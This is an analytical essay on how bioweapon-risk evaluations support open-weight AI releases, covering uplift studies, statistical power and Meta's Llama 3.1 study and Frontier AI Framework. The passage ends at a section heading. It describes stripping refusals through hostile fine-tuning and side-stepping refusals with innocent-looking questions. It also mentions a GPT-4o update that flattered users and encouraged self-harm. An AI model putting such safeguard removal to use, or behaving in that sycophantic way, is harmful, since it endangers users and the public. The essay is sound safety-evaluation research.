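# Biology evaluations in open-weight AI release decisions, from Llama 3.1 to gpt-oss

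## What a biology test has to show before model weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such models. Language models learn a good deal of biology in training, and developers can't recall a model once its weights are published. So before release, some developers run biology evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2024, developers have defended several releases partly by citing the results, which raises the question of how strongly such results can support a decision to release.

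### What publication permits, and what the developer loses

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of fragments of text, and by the end they store nearly all of the model's abilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has.

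Anyone who has the weights can run the model without permission, share it, or train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning). The purpose of publishing weights is to allow these uses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) includes among the benefits that a hospital can use a model without sending patient records to another company, and that scientists can keep studying a copy that the developer cannot retire.

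Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control how the model is used. A closed model runs on computers that its developer operates or supervises, so the developer can log requests, block dangerous answers with a separate filter, close a suspicious user's account, or withdraw the model. The developer receives no data from a downloaded copy, and users can choose not to run any filter published with the weights.

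*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases by whether they can be recalled. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can delete a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, treats deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

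### Why a refusal test says little

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This behavior, called refusal, is stored in the weights, so this safeguard comes with the downloaded model. In a refusal test, testers send the model requests that the developer's rules forbid and count how many it declines. A mild example is a request to forge a doctor's note. The result describes how the model will respond to ordinary users who run it unmodified.

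A model's refusal rate shows very little about what the model could do for someone who modifies it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study from OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe that developers had often estimated the harm of open-weight releases from refusal rates, which describe only the released version. They then trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. OpenAI calls a model trained this way a helpful-only version.

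OpenAI used its own training system for this, but an attacker needs much less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) estimates that removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Researchers have so far had modest success in making refusals harder to remove. When people other than their inventors tested them, the best defences that Casper and colleagues know of withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one competent team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

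A model may refuse every question about dangerous pathogens whether it knows a great deal about them or nothing at all, so its refusal rate does not measure its knowledge.

### Other kinds of biology evaluation

To find out what a model knows or can do, developers turn to proxy benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies.

A *proxy benchmark* is a set of harmless questions that stands in for a dangerous skill. For example, a model might be given a protocol for growing baker's yeast that sets the incubator far too hot, told that nothing grew, and asked what to change. A model that can find that mistake may also be able to find mistakes in more dangerous protocols, but this inference is the weak point of the method. For comparison, testers often put the same questions to human specialists, whose result is called the expert baseline. For one benchmark of 108 questions about faulty laboratory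 protocols, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience; their median score was 42%. A benchmark shows whether a model has a given piece of knowledge or skill in the form the testers wrote down.

In *expert red-teaming*, specialists question the model freely and follow up on promising answers. A brewery microbiologist might describe a spoiled batch of beer, press for detail and judge whether the advice would help a colleague. This can uncover abilities that no one thought to test in a benchmark. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describe the findings as existence proofs, meaning they show that the model can produce something worrying in at least one conversation. Such findings do not establish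 that non-experts in general would do better with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, add that red-teamers usually stop once the harmful text appears and seldom check what the same person could have found with a search engine.

An *uplift study* makes that comparison. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with the model, measured against a stated baseline without it. Imagine forty people, each with one biology course behind them, who write plans for making yoghurt from raw milk. Half have a search engine, half have a search engine and the model, and food scientists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio,

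U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it),

so that average grades of 45 and 30 would give U = 1.5. If nobody in the control group can do the task at all, the ratio has no finite value, and they treat that as a warning in its own right, since the model has then made something possible for people who could not do it before. They also recommend running the model alone on the task, to separate real collaboration from a person copying out the model's answer.

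A finding of "no uplift" is hard to interpret without knowing who took part, what the control group could use, and how large an effect would have counted. For biology, Gupta and colleagues admitted only people who had completed at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree, and they gave the control group ordinary web search. They also argue that a study should fix in advance what size of effect will count.

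### From a score to a release decision

To justify releasing a model's weights on the basis of a benchmark score, a developer has to infer from the tested version's score how capable the strongest version anyone could make from it would be. The developer then has to show how much that version would improve a real person's work, and how much that improvement would change the chance of harm. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

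A model can score low because it lacks the knowledge, because it refused to answer, or because the testers gave it only one attempt and no tools. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability before measuring it. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A high score can also mislead if the questions and answers were in the training data.

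To learn what the strongest modified version can do, testers have to modify the model themselves. They can remove its refusals, fine-tune it on relevant biology, and add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory or several attempts. Tse and colleagues say developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it. Nobody can try every modification, and Casper and colleagues report that safeguards that survive one type of attack often fail against another. The testers' best result is therefore a minimum for what attackers could achieve, and it can go out of date as tools and methods improve after publication.

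Few developers have published such work. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. The RAND publication *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation practices suited to such models. One family met all four, and most met none.

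Measuring how much a model improves a person's work requires an uplift study, ideally with the modified model. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they choose a harmless task and assume that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first testing that assumption on other safe tasks, and relying on a proxy only if it predicts results on similar tasks reasonably well. A good written plan also may not lead to success in the laboratory, where work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Trials in real laboratories provide direct evidence on this.

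No existing experiment measures the chance of harm. That chance depends on how many people would try to cause harm, whether they could get materials and a laboratory, and whether companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says that a limit stated as a probability of harm would measure risk most directly but would be hard to apply reliably. The association's members mostly set their limits on capability instead.

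The most important threshold in the gpt-oss case is *High* capability in biology, as defined in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches it by giving novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what such a person could do without the model but with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold concerns how much the model improves a person's work. It doesn't cover the number of attackers or their chance of success, and OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words like this leave developers to use their own judgement. It advises them to combine several evaluations, since a single one is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

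A biology evaluation is most reassuring when the strongest version of the model that capable testers can build still fails at a skill no weapon-maker could do without. If the skill really is indispensable and the testers did their best, the later steps toward a weapon hardly need evidence. A high score does not prove that the model would help a novice make a weapon, because other questions remain open, including whether the novice could do the lab work and obtain the materials.

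### Absolute and marginal risk

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs a sound estimate of its danger and must say what that estimate will be compared with. *Absolute risk* is the danger a model poses, measured against a fixed standard. *Marginal risk* is the danger its release adds to what existing models and other resources already allow. Kapoor and colleagues argued for the marginal standard in 2024, finding that most studies of misuse had not compared open models with what people could already do using closed models or a web search.

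The absolute and marginal standards can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose that 5 novices in 100 can complete some worrying task with a search engine, and that a developer has decided not to publish any model that raises the figure above 20. An open-weight model already in circulation raises it to 30, and the developer's new model would raise it to 31. The new model fails the absolute standard because 31 is well above 20, but it easily passes the marginal standard because it adds only one novice in 100 compared with the model anyone can already download.

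Both answers are reasonable replies to different questions. Withholding the new model would prevent almost no harm while the older one remains available, and the public would lose any good it might do. But if every developer reasons this way, ten releases that each add two novices will raise the figure from 30 to 50 without any model looking dangerous compared with its predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and concludes that marginal comparisons need to be paired with a stable limit. A baseline fixed in a past year, like OpenAI's 2021 tools, serves a similar purpose because it does not rise with each new model. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that a fixed year can work indefinitely, since the surrounding risks also change.

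Tse and colleagues would also set the absolute limit lower for open weights than for closed models, because published weights lack the monitoring and access controls that reduce some of the danger from a closed model.

### Finding no effect and showing there is none

Reassuring studies often report "no statistically significant difference" between people with and without a model, but this doesn't show that the model has no effect. If a study has 20 people in each group, and 2 succeed without the model and 4 with it, the success rate has doubled, yet the difference is far from significant. A rough 95% interval for the true effect runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 32, so the data fit a harmless model and a very dangerous one about equally well.

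Gupta and colleagues describe an early RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The difference in plan quality had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the model.

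Vaccaro and colleagues recommend supporting a claim of safety with equivalence testing, in which researchers state beforehand the largest effect they could tolerate and then show that the plausible range of effects lies inside that bound. This takes many participants. If the bound is 5 percentage points and both groups have a 10% success rate, each group needs about 280 people for the 95% interval to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because here a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

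### The cases in order of date

- July 2024: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1. Outside groups test DeepSeek's models, and Alibaba's Qwen models, after release.
- February 2025: Meta issues its Frontier AI Framework.
- April 2025: Meta publishes the first Llama 4 models.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.
- April 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark and withholds its weights.

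## Llama 3.1 405B: the attack-planning study of 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In its launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta called the largest the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones, and invited developers to customise the models fully and train them on new data. Before the release, Meta had run an uplift study on chemical and biological weapons. Small teams wrote plans for a fictitious attack, some with Llama's help and some without, and experts graded the plans. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a 92-page technical paper by Meta's Llama Team, describes the study in five paragraphs of section 5.4.5.

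### How Meta ran the study

Meta recruited participants based on their scientific or operational experience and put them in teams of two. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations.

Each team had six hours to write an operational plan for a chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover four stages, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. The scenarios encouraged teams to address practical difficulties such as restricted materials and the risk of detection. Specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons helped Meta design the exercise.

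Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model, in either the 70B or the 405B version, that could search the web, read PDF files, run Python code and send calculations to Wolfram Alpha, an online calculation service. Meta gathered hundreds of relevant scientific papers by keyword search and loaded them into the system so that the model could look up passages while it answered, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

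Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded each stage of every plan on measures that included scientific accuracy, level of detail and probability of success. Meta then used a Delphi process to reduce bias and disagreement among the graders. In this process, experts typically score on their own, read one another's scores and reasons, and revise. Meta combined the stage scores into one score for each plan.

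Pooling scores can hide an important gain, because an attack fails if any one stage fails. Suppose an unaided team scores 60, 20, 60 and 60 on the four stages, and a model lifts the 20 to 50. The average rises only from 50 to 57.5, although the model has fixed the stage that would have stopped the plan. Meta does not give its pooling formula, so we don't know how large this problem is. In their later study for Amazon, Gupta and colleagues tested each stage and each measure separately, and counted a large enough improvement on any one of them as uplift. They used a stricter significance test because testing many measures produces more false positives.

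### The result and the conclusion about release

Meta found "no significant uplift in performance related to usage of the Llama 3 model". It reports the same result for all the Llama teams together, for the 70B and 405B models separately, and for the chemical and biological scenarios separately. After checking the results with weapons specialists, Meta saw only "a low risk" that releasing the models would "increase ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks.

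The phrase "ecosystem risk" makes this a claim about marginal risk, but the experiment used a more demanding comparison. Meta compared Llama with the internet alone, although people could already use other capable language models in July 2024. If Llama truly gave no help beyond a web search, its release would pass both a marginal and an absolute standard. However, Meta does not explain how it kept the control teams from using chatbots available on the web. Any such use would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

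Meta went a little further in its public statement of the same day, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), writing that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" with the 405B model. Judging whether an uplift is meaningful requires an estimate of its size, which Meta did not publish.

Other developers have since used releases such as Llama 3.1 as the baseline for claims about how much risk their own models add. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the developer judges that its model adds no material biological-weapons capability beyond that of existing open-weight models.

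### What Meta did not publish

The paper omits most of the figures that a reader would need to judge the result:

- the number of teams, in total or in each condition
- the average scores, and the size of the difference between the conditions
- a confidence interval or p-value for that difference
- the effect size that Meta designed the study to detect
- whether Meta assigned teams at random, and whether the graders knew which teams had used Llama
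- whether the model that the teams used still refused harmful requests.

Meta says that it ran a preliminary study, with "a robust power analysis" to ensure that the sample was large enough. But a sample can only be large enough to detect effects above some minimum size, so this assurance means little unless Meta states that size. In its public statement, Meta also says that external experts took part, but it gives no figures and does not appear to have published any since.

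Vaccaro and colleagues list Meta's evaluation among uplift studies with inadequate samples, missing control groups or inconsistent methods. The chemical and biological study had a control group, so that criticism does not apply to it. Outsiders cannot check either the criticism of the sample or Meta's assurance about it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to disclose as much about task design as they safely can. That would excuse Meta for withholding its scenarios and the plans, but the number of teams and the width of a confidence interval would be of no use to an attacker. Other developers also reported too little. Gupta and colleagues note that no model report met the STREAM criteria when the standard's developers applied them. Fuller reporting is possible, though. The *Beam Model Technical Report* plots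 each participant's total score in its uplift study.

### The cyber study in the same paper

The same section of the Llama paper summarises an uplift study on hacking, and for this study Meta does give the number of participants. There were 62 volunteers, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 novices. Meta concludes that both groups showed "insignificant uplift" compared with using the internet alone. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues published the details on the same day in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), so readers can see which results that phrase describes.

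Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated break-in using only the internet, then an hour on a different break-in of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405B model. Each break-in had four phases. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a gain of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice finished all four phases in either hour.

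Wan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A shortage of supervisors, volunteers and accounts on the hacking site kept the sample smaller than they wanted, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice might explain the novices' gain, but time pressure in the second hour might equally have hidden a larger one. All the volunteers were Meta employees, who may not resemble real attackers. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell whether the model, chance or bias produced the difference.

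In the main paper, "insignificant uplift" described a 22% improvement among novices that might or might not have been real. Meta publicly reported this as no "meaningful uplift", the same words it used for chemical and biological weapons. In the weapons study, "no significant uplift" could likewise mean a moderate gain, no change or a loss.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If a study has *n* teams in each arm, and scores have the same standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in both arms, then the difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical error from chance alone, of √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

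An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. This gives

smallest detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical studies with Meta's design of two-person teams.

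| Teams per arm | People in total | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | Largest effect that a bare "not significant" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 1.0 standard deviations | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 30 | 120 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the control teams' plans average 40 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15. An effect of 0.7 standard deviations would raise the average to about 51. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical Llama team would then beat about three-quarters of the control teams. A study with 30 teams per arm would still miss an effect of that size one time in five. It would miss an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, or six points, about two times in three.

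The last column shows which effect sizes a null result rules out when the developer publishes nothing else. "Not significant" means that the observed difference was less than 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval extends another 1.96 standard errors above the observed difference, so its upper end could be as high as 3.92 standard errors. With 30 teams per arm, that is about one standard deviation. If Meta had used 30 teams per arm and also reported an observed difference of zero, that figure would have halved the upper end to about half a standard deviation.

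Results for subgroups are weaker still. If half the teams in each arm of the study with 30 teams per arm planned a biological attack, the biology comparison would have 15 teams on each side and could detect only effects of about 1.0 standard deviations or larger. If half the Llama teams also used the 405B model, only seven or eight biology teams would have used it. Comparing them with the 15 controls could detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or larger. That comparison bears most directly on the biological risk of releasing the largest model. Meta reports results by model and by type of weapon, but no analysis that combines the two.

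An average score can also hide the outcome that matters most. If a model made one hopeless plan in 20 workable, adding 40 points to that plan's score and nothing to the others, the average would rise by only two points. A study would need nearly 900 teams per arm to detect that rise.

Whether this counts against Meta depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning a study around a fivefold improvement in performance. Fifteen teams per arm might well be enough to detect that. The 95% power they recommend raises the multiplier in the formula from 2.8 to 3.6, and 30 teams per arm could then detect an effect of about 0.9. Meta did not state the smallest uplift that would have worried it, so readers cannot assess whether its threshold was reasonable.

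Earlier studies had found similar results and had similar limits. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists RAND's experiment, which had 45 participants, and an OpenAI study of 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates. Neither found significant uplift. If OpenAI split each group evenly between the two conditions, its study could detect effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger within each group. Agreement among several small studies is some evidence against a very large effect, but they could all have missed a moderate one.

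The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues was larger. In biology, the researchers compared the plans of 49 people who used a model from the start with 90 plans that others had written using only web search. By the same arithmetic, adjusted for unequal groups, the smallest difference that design can detect is about half a standard deviation, or somewhat more after correcting for testing many measures. In a further comparison, 45 of the web-search planners revised their own plans with the model's help. Graders who did not know which plans had involved the model found no material uplift for biology, although they rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the assisted biology plans. Under the same rules, the study did find material uplift for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider deployment. The radiological result shows that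 the method can detect uplift, which makes the null result for biology more convincing.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers tried out a test protocol. After the pilot, the researchers concluded that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. They would rather record in detail how people use an AI system and respond to errors. Meta's report is also thin by that standard. Meta says it designed the study to yield qualitative as well as quantitative outcomes, but the report does not describe how any team used Llama or where the model helped or misled them.

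### Which version of the model did the teams use?

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted Congress to set safety standards for AI, criticized Meta's testing as "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) argued that Meta, as far as one could tell from its paper, had tested only the version trained to be safe. The group noted that others had stripped the safeguards from the earlier Llama 2 for $200, and it saw no evidence that Meta had removed them from Llama 3.1 and then tested whether the model would help with biological weapons.

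An attacker did not need to strip the safety measures from this release, because Meta also published the base 405B model, which had not been through the later stage of training that adds them. Anyone who accepts the licence can download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A base model only continues text and needs further training to become a useful assistant, but the licence allows users to modify it. An accompanying policy forbids weapons development, though that would do little to deter someone planning an attack.

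If the teams used the safety-trained version, refusals alone could have produced the null result. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta reports that the 405B model gave forbidden answers about indiscriminate weapons too rarely for one of the company's internal tests to measure the rate. Teams could have got around some refusals by asking innocent-looking questions about laboratory methods, but if the model refused their direct questions, they would have had to rely mostly on the web, like the control group.

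Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), a newsletter post on the release, and took it further, arguing that testers should have the model without safeguards and ideally the chance to strengthen it with scaffolding and fine-tuning. Mowshowitz was still more than 99% confident that the model was safe enough, but because of experience with other models of GPT-4's class rather than Meta's tests, which Mowshowitz thought would probably have missed any danger.

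Meta has a reasonable defense, because the Center for AI Policy inferred its claim from what the paper left out, and the companion study points the other way. Wan and colleagues gave the hackers in their study an "unmoderated" Llama 3 405B and used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 to test phishing. Meta therefore had such versions before the release and saw why a capability test needs them. It may well have used one in the weapons study too, though it could have settled the matter by identifying the version in the paper.

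The study was a serious attempt at measurement by the standards of 2024. Many developers relied on refusal rates or multiple-choice questions, whereas Meta observed people at work, compared them with a control group and had experts judge the results. The teams also had a stronger system than the model alone, because web search and a library of scientific papers can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. This partly met Mowshowitz's call for scaffolding, but Meta does not report any fine-tuning on biology, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later. Even if the teams had a version that never refused, the study would not show what a determined group could do by training the model further.

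### Written plans and laboratory work

The teams wrote plans and the experts estimated how likely they were to succeed, but nobody carried out any part of the plans. Gupta and colleagues consider this limit inherent in such research, and describe expert estimates of success as projections without an empirical basis.

Even a large uplift in planning might add little danger, since carrying out a plan also takes tacit knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* makes the related point that access to biological knowledge is only one of the steps that lead to harm.

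The study could also understate how much a model helps. A model might add little to a written plan, which a capable person can put together using a search engine, yet help a novice weeks later to work out why an experiment failed. A six-hour desk exercise cannot detect that kind of help, which researchers have since looked for in laboratory trials with novices. The time limit could also have distorted the comparison, since with more time the control teams might have caught up by searching, or the Llama teams might have learned to use the model better.

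In the Llama 3 paper, Meta says it wanted to find out whether Llama could help people plan attacks. The public statement widens this to whether it could help them "plan or carry out attacks", although the tests it describes also consist of attack plans and expert review. The study offers some evidence, of unknown strength, about planning, and almost none about execution. The next year Meta adopted a Frontier AI Framework that defines its high and moderate risk thresholds by how much uplift a model provides towards a threat scenario. Its release decisions therefore came to depend on the amount of uplift, which Meta had left out of the Llama 3 paper.

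## Meta's Frontier AI Framework: biological thresholds for release

In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, Meta joined other developers in promising to identify thresholds of intolerable risk. It set out these thresholds on 3 February 2025 in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy described Meta's acceptance that some models may be too dangerous to release as a "refreshing concession" from a company known for promoting open-source AI.

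Meta still released its models openly by default, and the thresholds defined the exceptions. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, a statement accompanying the Framework, Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology.

### The outcomes Meta wants to prevent

Meta starts from a disaster, works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, and asks what capabilities a model would need in order to help. It considers an outcome only if it meets four conditions. There must be a plausible route to it, and testers must be able to simulate part of that route. The harm must be catastrophic. It must also be "net new", meaning that existing tools and resources do not allow it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

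The framework lists three chemical and biological outcomes, labelled CB 1 to CB 3. For each, Meta describes one or two threat scenarios and gives examples of enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need for the scenario to succeed.

| Outcome | Threat scenarios | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1: people of low or moderate skill gain known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons | Small groups learn enough to succeed at complex scientific work | Graduate-level biology and chemistry; PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty; explaining technical material to non-experts |
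| | Small groups can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols | Reproducing complete protocols; interpreting images and data |
| CB 2: highly skilled people gain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones | A well-resourced group produces a high-impact agent at scale, or brings a lesser one up to that level | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty; for the second route, use of biological design tools |
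| CB 3: highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up development | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty; use of biological design tools |

Meta does not publish the steps within each scenario or the full lists of capabilities, saying it is still working out how to balance transparency and security.

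Meta based its thresholds on outcomes for two main reasons. First, capabilities change quickly while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same, so thresholds tied to disasters should last longer. Second, most of the capabilities in the table also have good uses. PhD-level biology is as useful to a vaccine laboratory as to an attacker, and Meta argues that a threshold based on capability alone would overstate the risk and hold back useful models. The Frontier Model Forum, of which Meta is a member, agrees that outcome-based thresholds connect a model directly to real harm, but adds that developers find it hard to define and test realistic scenarios.

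### How a model would pass through the procedure

Suppose Meta is training a language model, K, and plans to publish its weights. Before training, staff predict K's capabilities and choose a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to track its progress against. They expect K to match but not surpass the best available models.

It is unclear whether Meta's Frontier AI Framework would apply to an open-weight model that only matched the most advanced models. In the introduction, Meta applies the Framework to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it defines frontier AI as models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, the Framework would not cover a model that only matched them.

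If the Framework applies, Meta tests an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) for the enabling capabilities. Meta calls this an "absence validation test", because a model that lacks an essential capability should not be able to enable the scenario. Suppose K does well on every capability listed for the first CB 1 scenario but cannot reliably interpret images of experiments, a capability listed for the second. Meta would evaluate K more deeply for the first scenario. For the second, it would continue training and monitor K's ability to interpret these images.

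The Center for AI Policy objects to the requirement that a model show all of the enabling capabilities, since a model that helps with only one important step would fall below the threshold. This objection is a little too strong, because the requirement applies to the first round of testing, and Meta says it may also run uplift studies to distinguish high-risk models from moderate-risk ones. But Meta does not promise a study for every model that fails the first test, and requiring the full set makes sense only if attackers must get every capability from one model. Someone using K could use another model to interpret the images, and the highly skilled groups in CB 2 may already have the PhD-level proficiency that Meta looks for in the model.

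Meta has no fixed set of tests for the deeper evaluation. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes two methods that would suit it. A bottleneck assessment tests one ability, such as laboratory skill among novices, that experts think limits what attackers can do. In a threat simulation, people attempt a substantial part of a scenario from start to finish.

Meta says it prepares the test version of a model with the tools and scaffolding a particular attacker might use. It may also consider the attacker's budget and access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. Hostile fine-tuning would be the obvious addition for an open-weight model. Meta promises in general terms to assess how a model's capabilities might be enhanced, but it does not mention fine-tuning when it describes how it prepares the test version.

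Suppose Meta recruits 200 small teams of novices for a harmless task of similar difficulty. Half the teams have textbooks and the web, and the other half also have model K. In the first group 10 teams succeed, and in the second 30 do. Leaving chance variation aside, K has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Senior staff then assign K one of three risk levels.

| Level | When it applies | What Meta does |
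|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Releases it, with mitigations that depend on the test results and release plan |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable any scenario | Does not release it; limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Stops development; limits access to a small number of experts |

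Ten teams managed without K, so the model is hardly essential and its risk would probably not be rated critical. If the staff consider 20 points significant, the risk is high and Meta withholds the weights. Otherwise the risk is moderate and Meta can release them.

A high rating would be hard to lower if Meta still planned to publish the model's weights. Meta lists fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking certain countries and releasing the model in stages as mitigations. Few of these would work once the weights were public, so Meta would probably have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or offer it only as a closed service.

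Offering K as a closed service could lower its risk level, because Meta judges risk in the planned form of deployment. This is reasonable, since a company can monitor a closed service. But it also makes Meta's promise to stop developing critical models easy to avoid. A model is critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it proposes, and Meta can usually propose a narrower one.

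### When a model "uniquely" enables an attack

Meta treats a model as uniquely enabling a threat scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This definition is flawed because if two models each provide enough help for the scenario to occur, neither counts as uniquely enabling it.

Suppose Meta is assessing a model, K, after a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, J. Either model would let novices complete a scenario they could not complete before. Without K, the attackers would use J, so K does not uniquely enable the scenario. If K is also available, neither does J. On a literal reading, then, a model can be critical only while attackers have no equally useful alternative.

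The answer is less clear if J is closed. J's developer might block the dangerous answers and ban the users who ask for them, while K would run unsupervised on an attacker's computer. K could then be indispensable because of how Meta released it, even though it is no more capable than J. Meta's attention to the form of deployment supports this reading, but the definition is ambiguous. The Center for AI Policy raised this ambiguity three days after Meta published the Framework, asking whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same.

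The question about human experts matters most for CB 2. A well-resourced group of specialists might eventually succeed without any AI, so Meta would struggle to show that the scenario would not occur without its model. CB 3 may be easier to satisfy because Meta describes that scenario as a speed-up, and a group could need a model to work that fast even if it would eventually have succeeded without one.

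The "net new" condition creates a similar problem at an earlier stage. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum takes the existing tools in that condition to include other frontier models. On that reading, CB 1 would no longer be net new if a rival's model made it achievable. Meta says it might remove outcomes that no longer meet its conditions, so it could then drop CB 1 and the thresholds that depend on it. Nothing suggests that Meta planned to do this. In the framework's April 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta judges "net new" as though general-purpose AI were unavailable and replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard.

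The "uniquely enable" criterion determines when Meta stops developing a model. Meta already withholds a model at the high risk level, which depends on significant uplift. The baseline for measuring uplift therefore affects what the public can download more than "uniquely enable" does, despite the attention that phrase received.

### How the baseline rises

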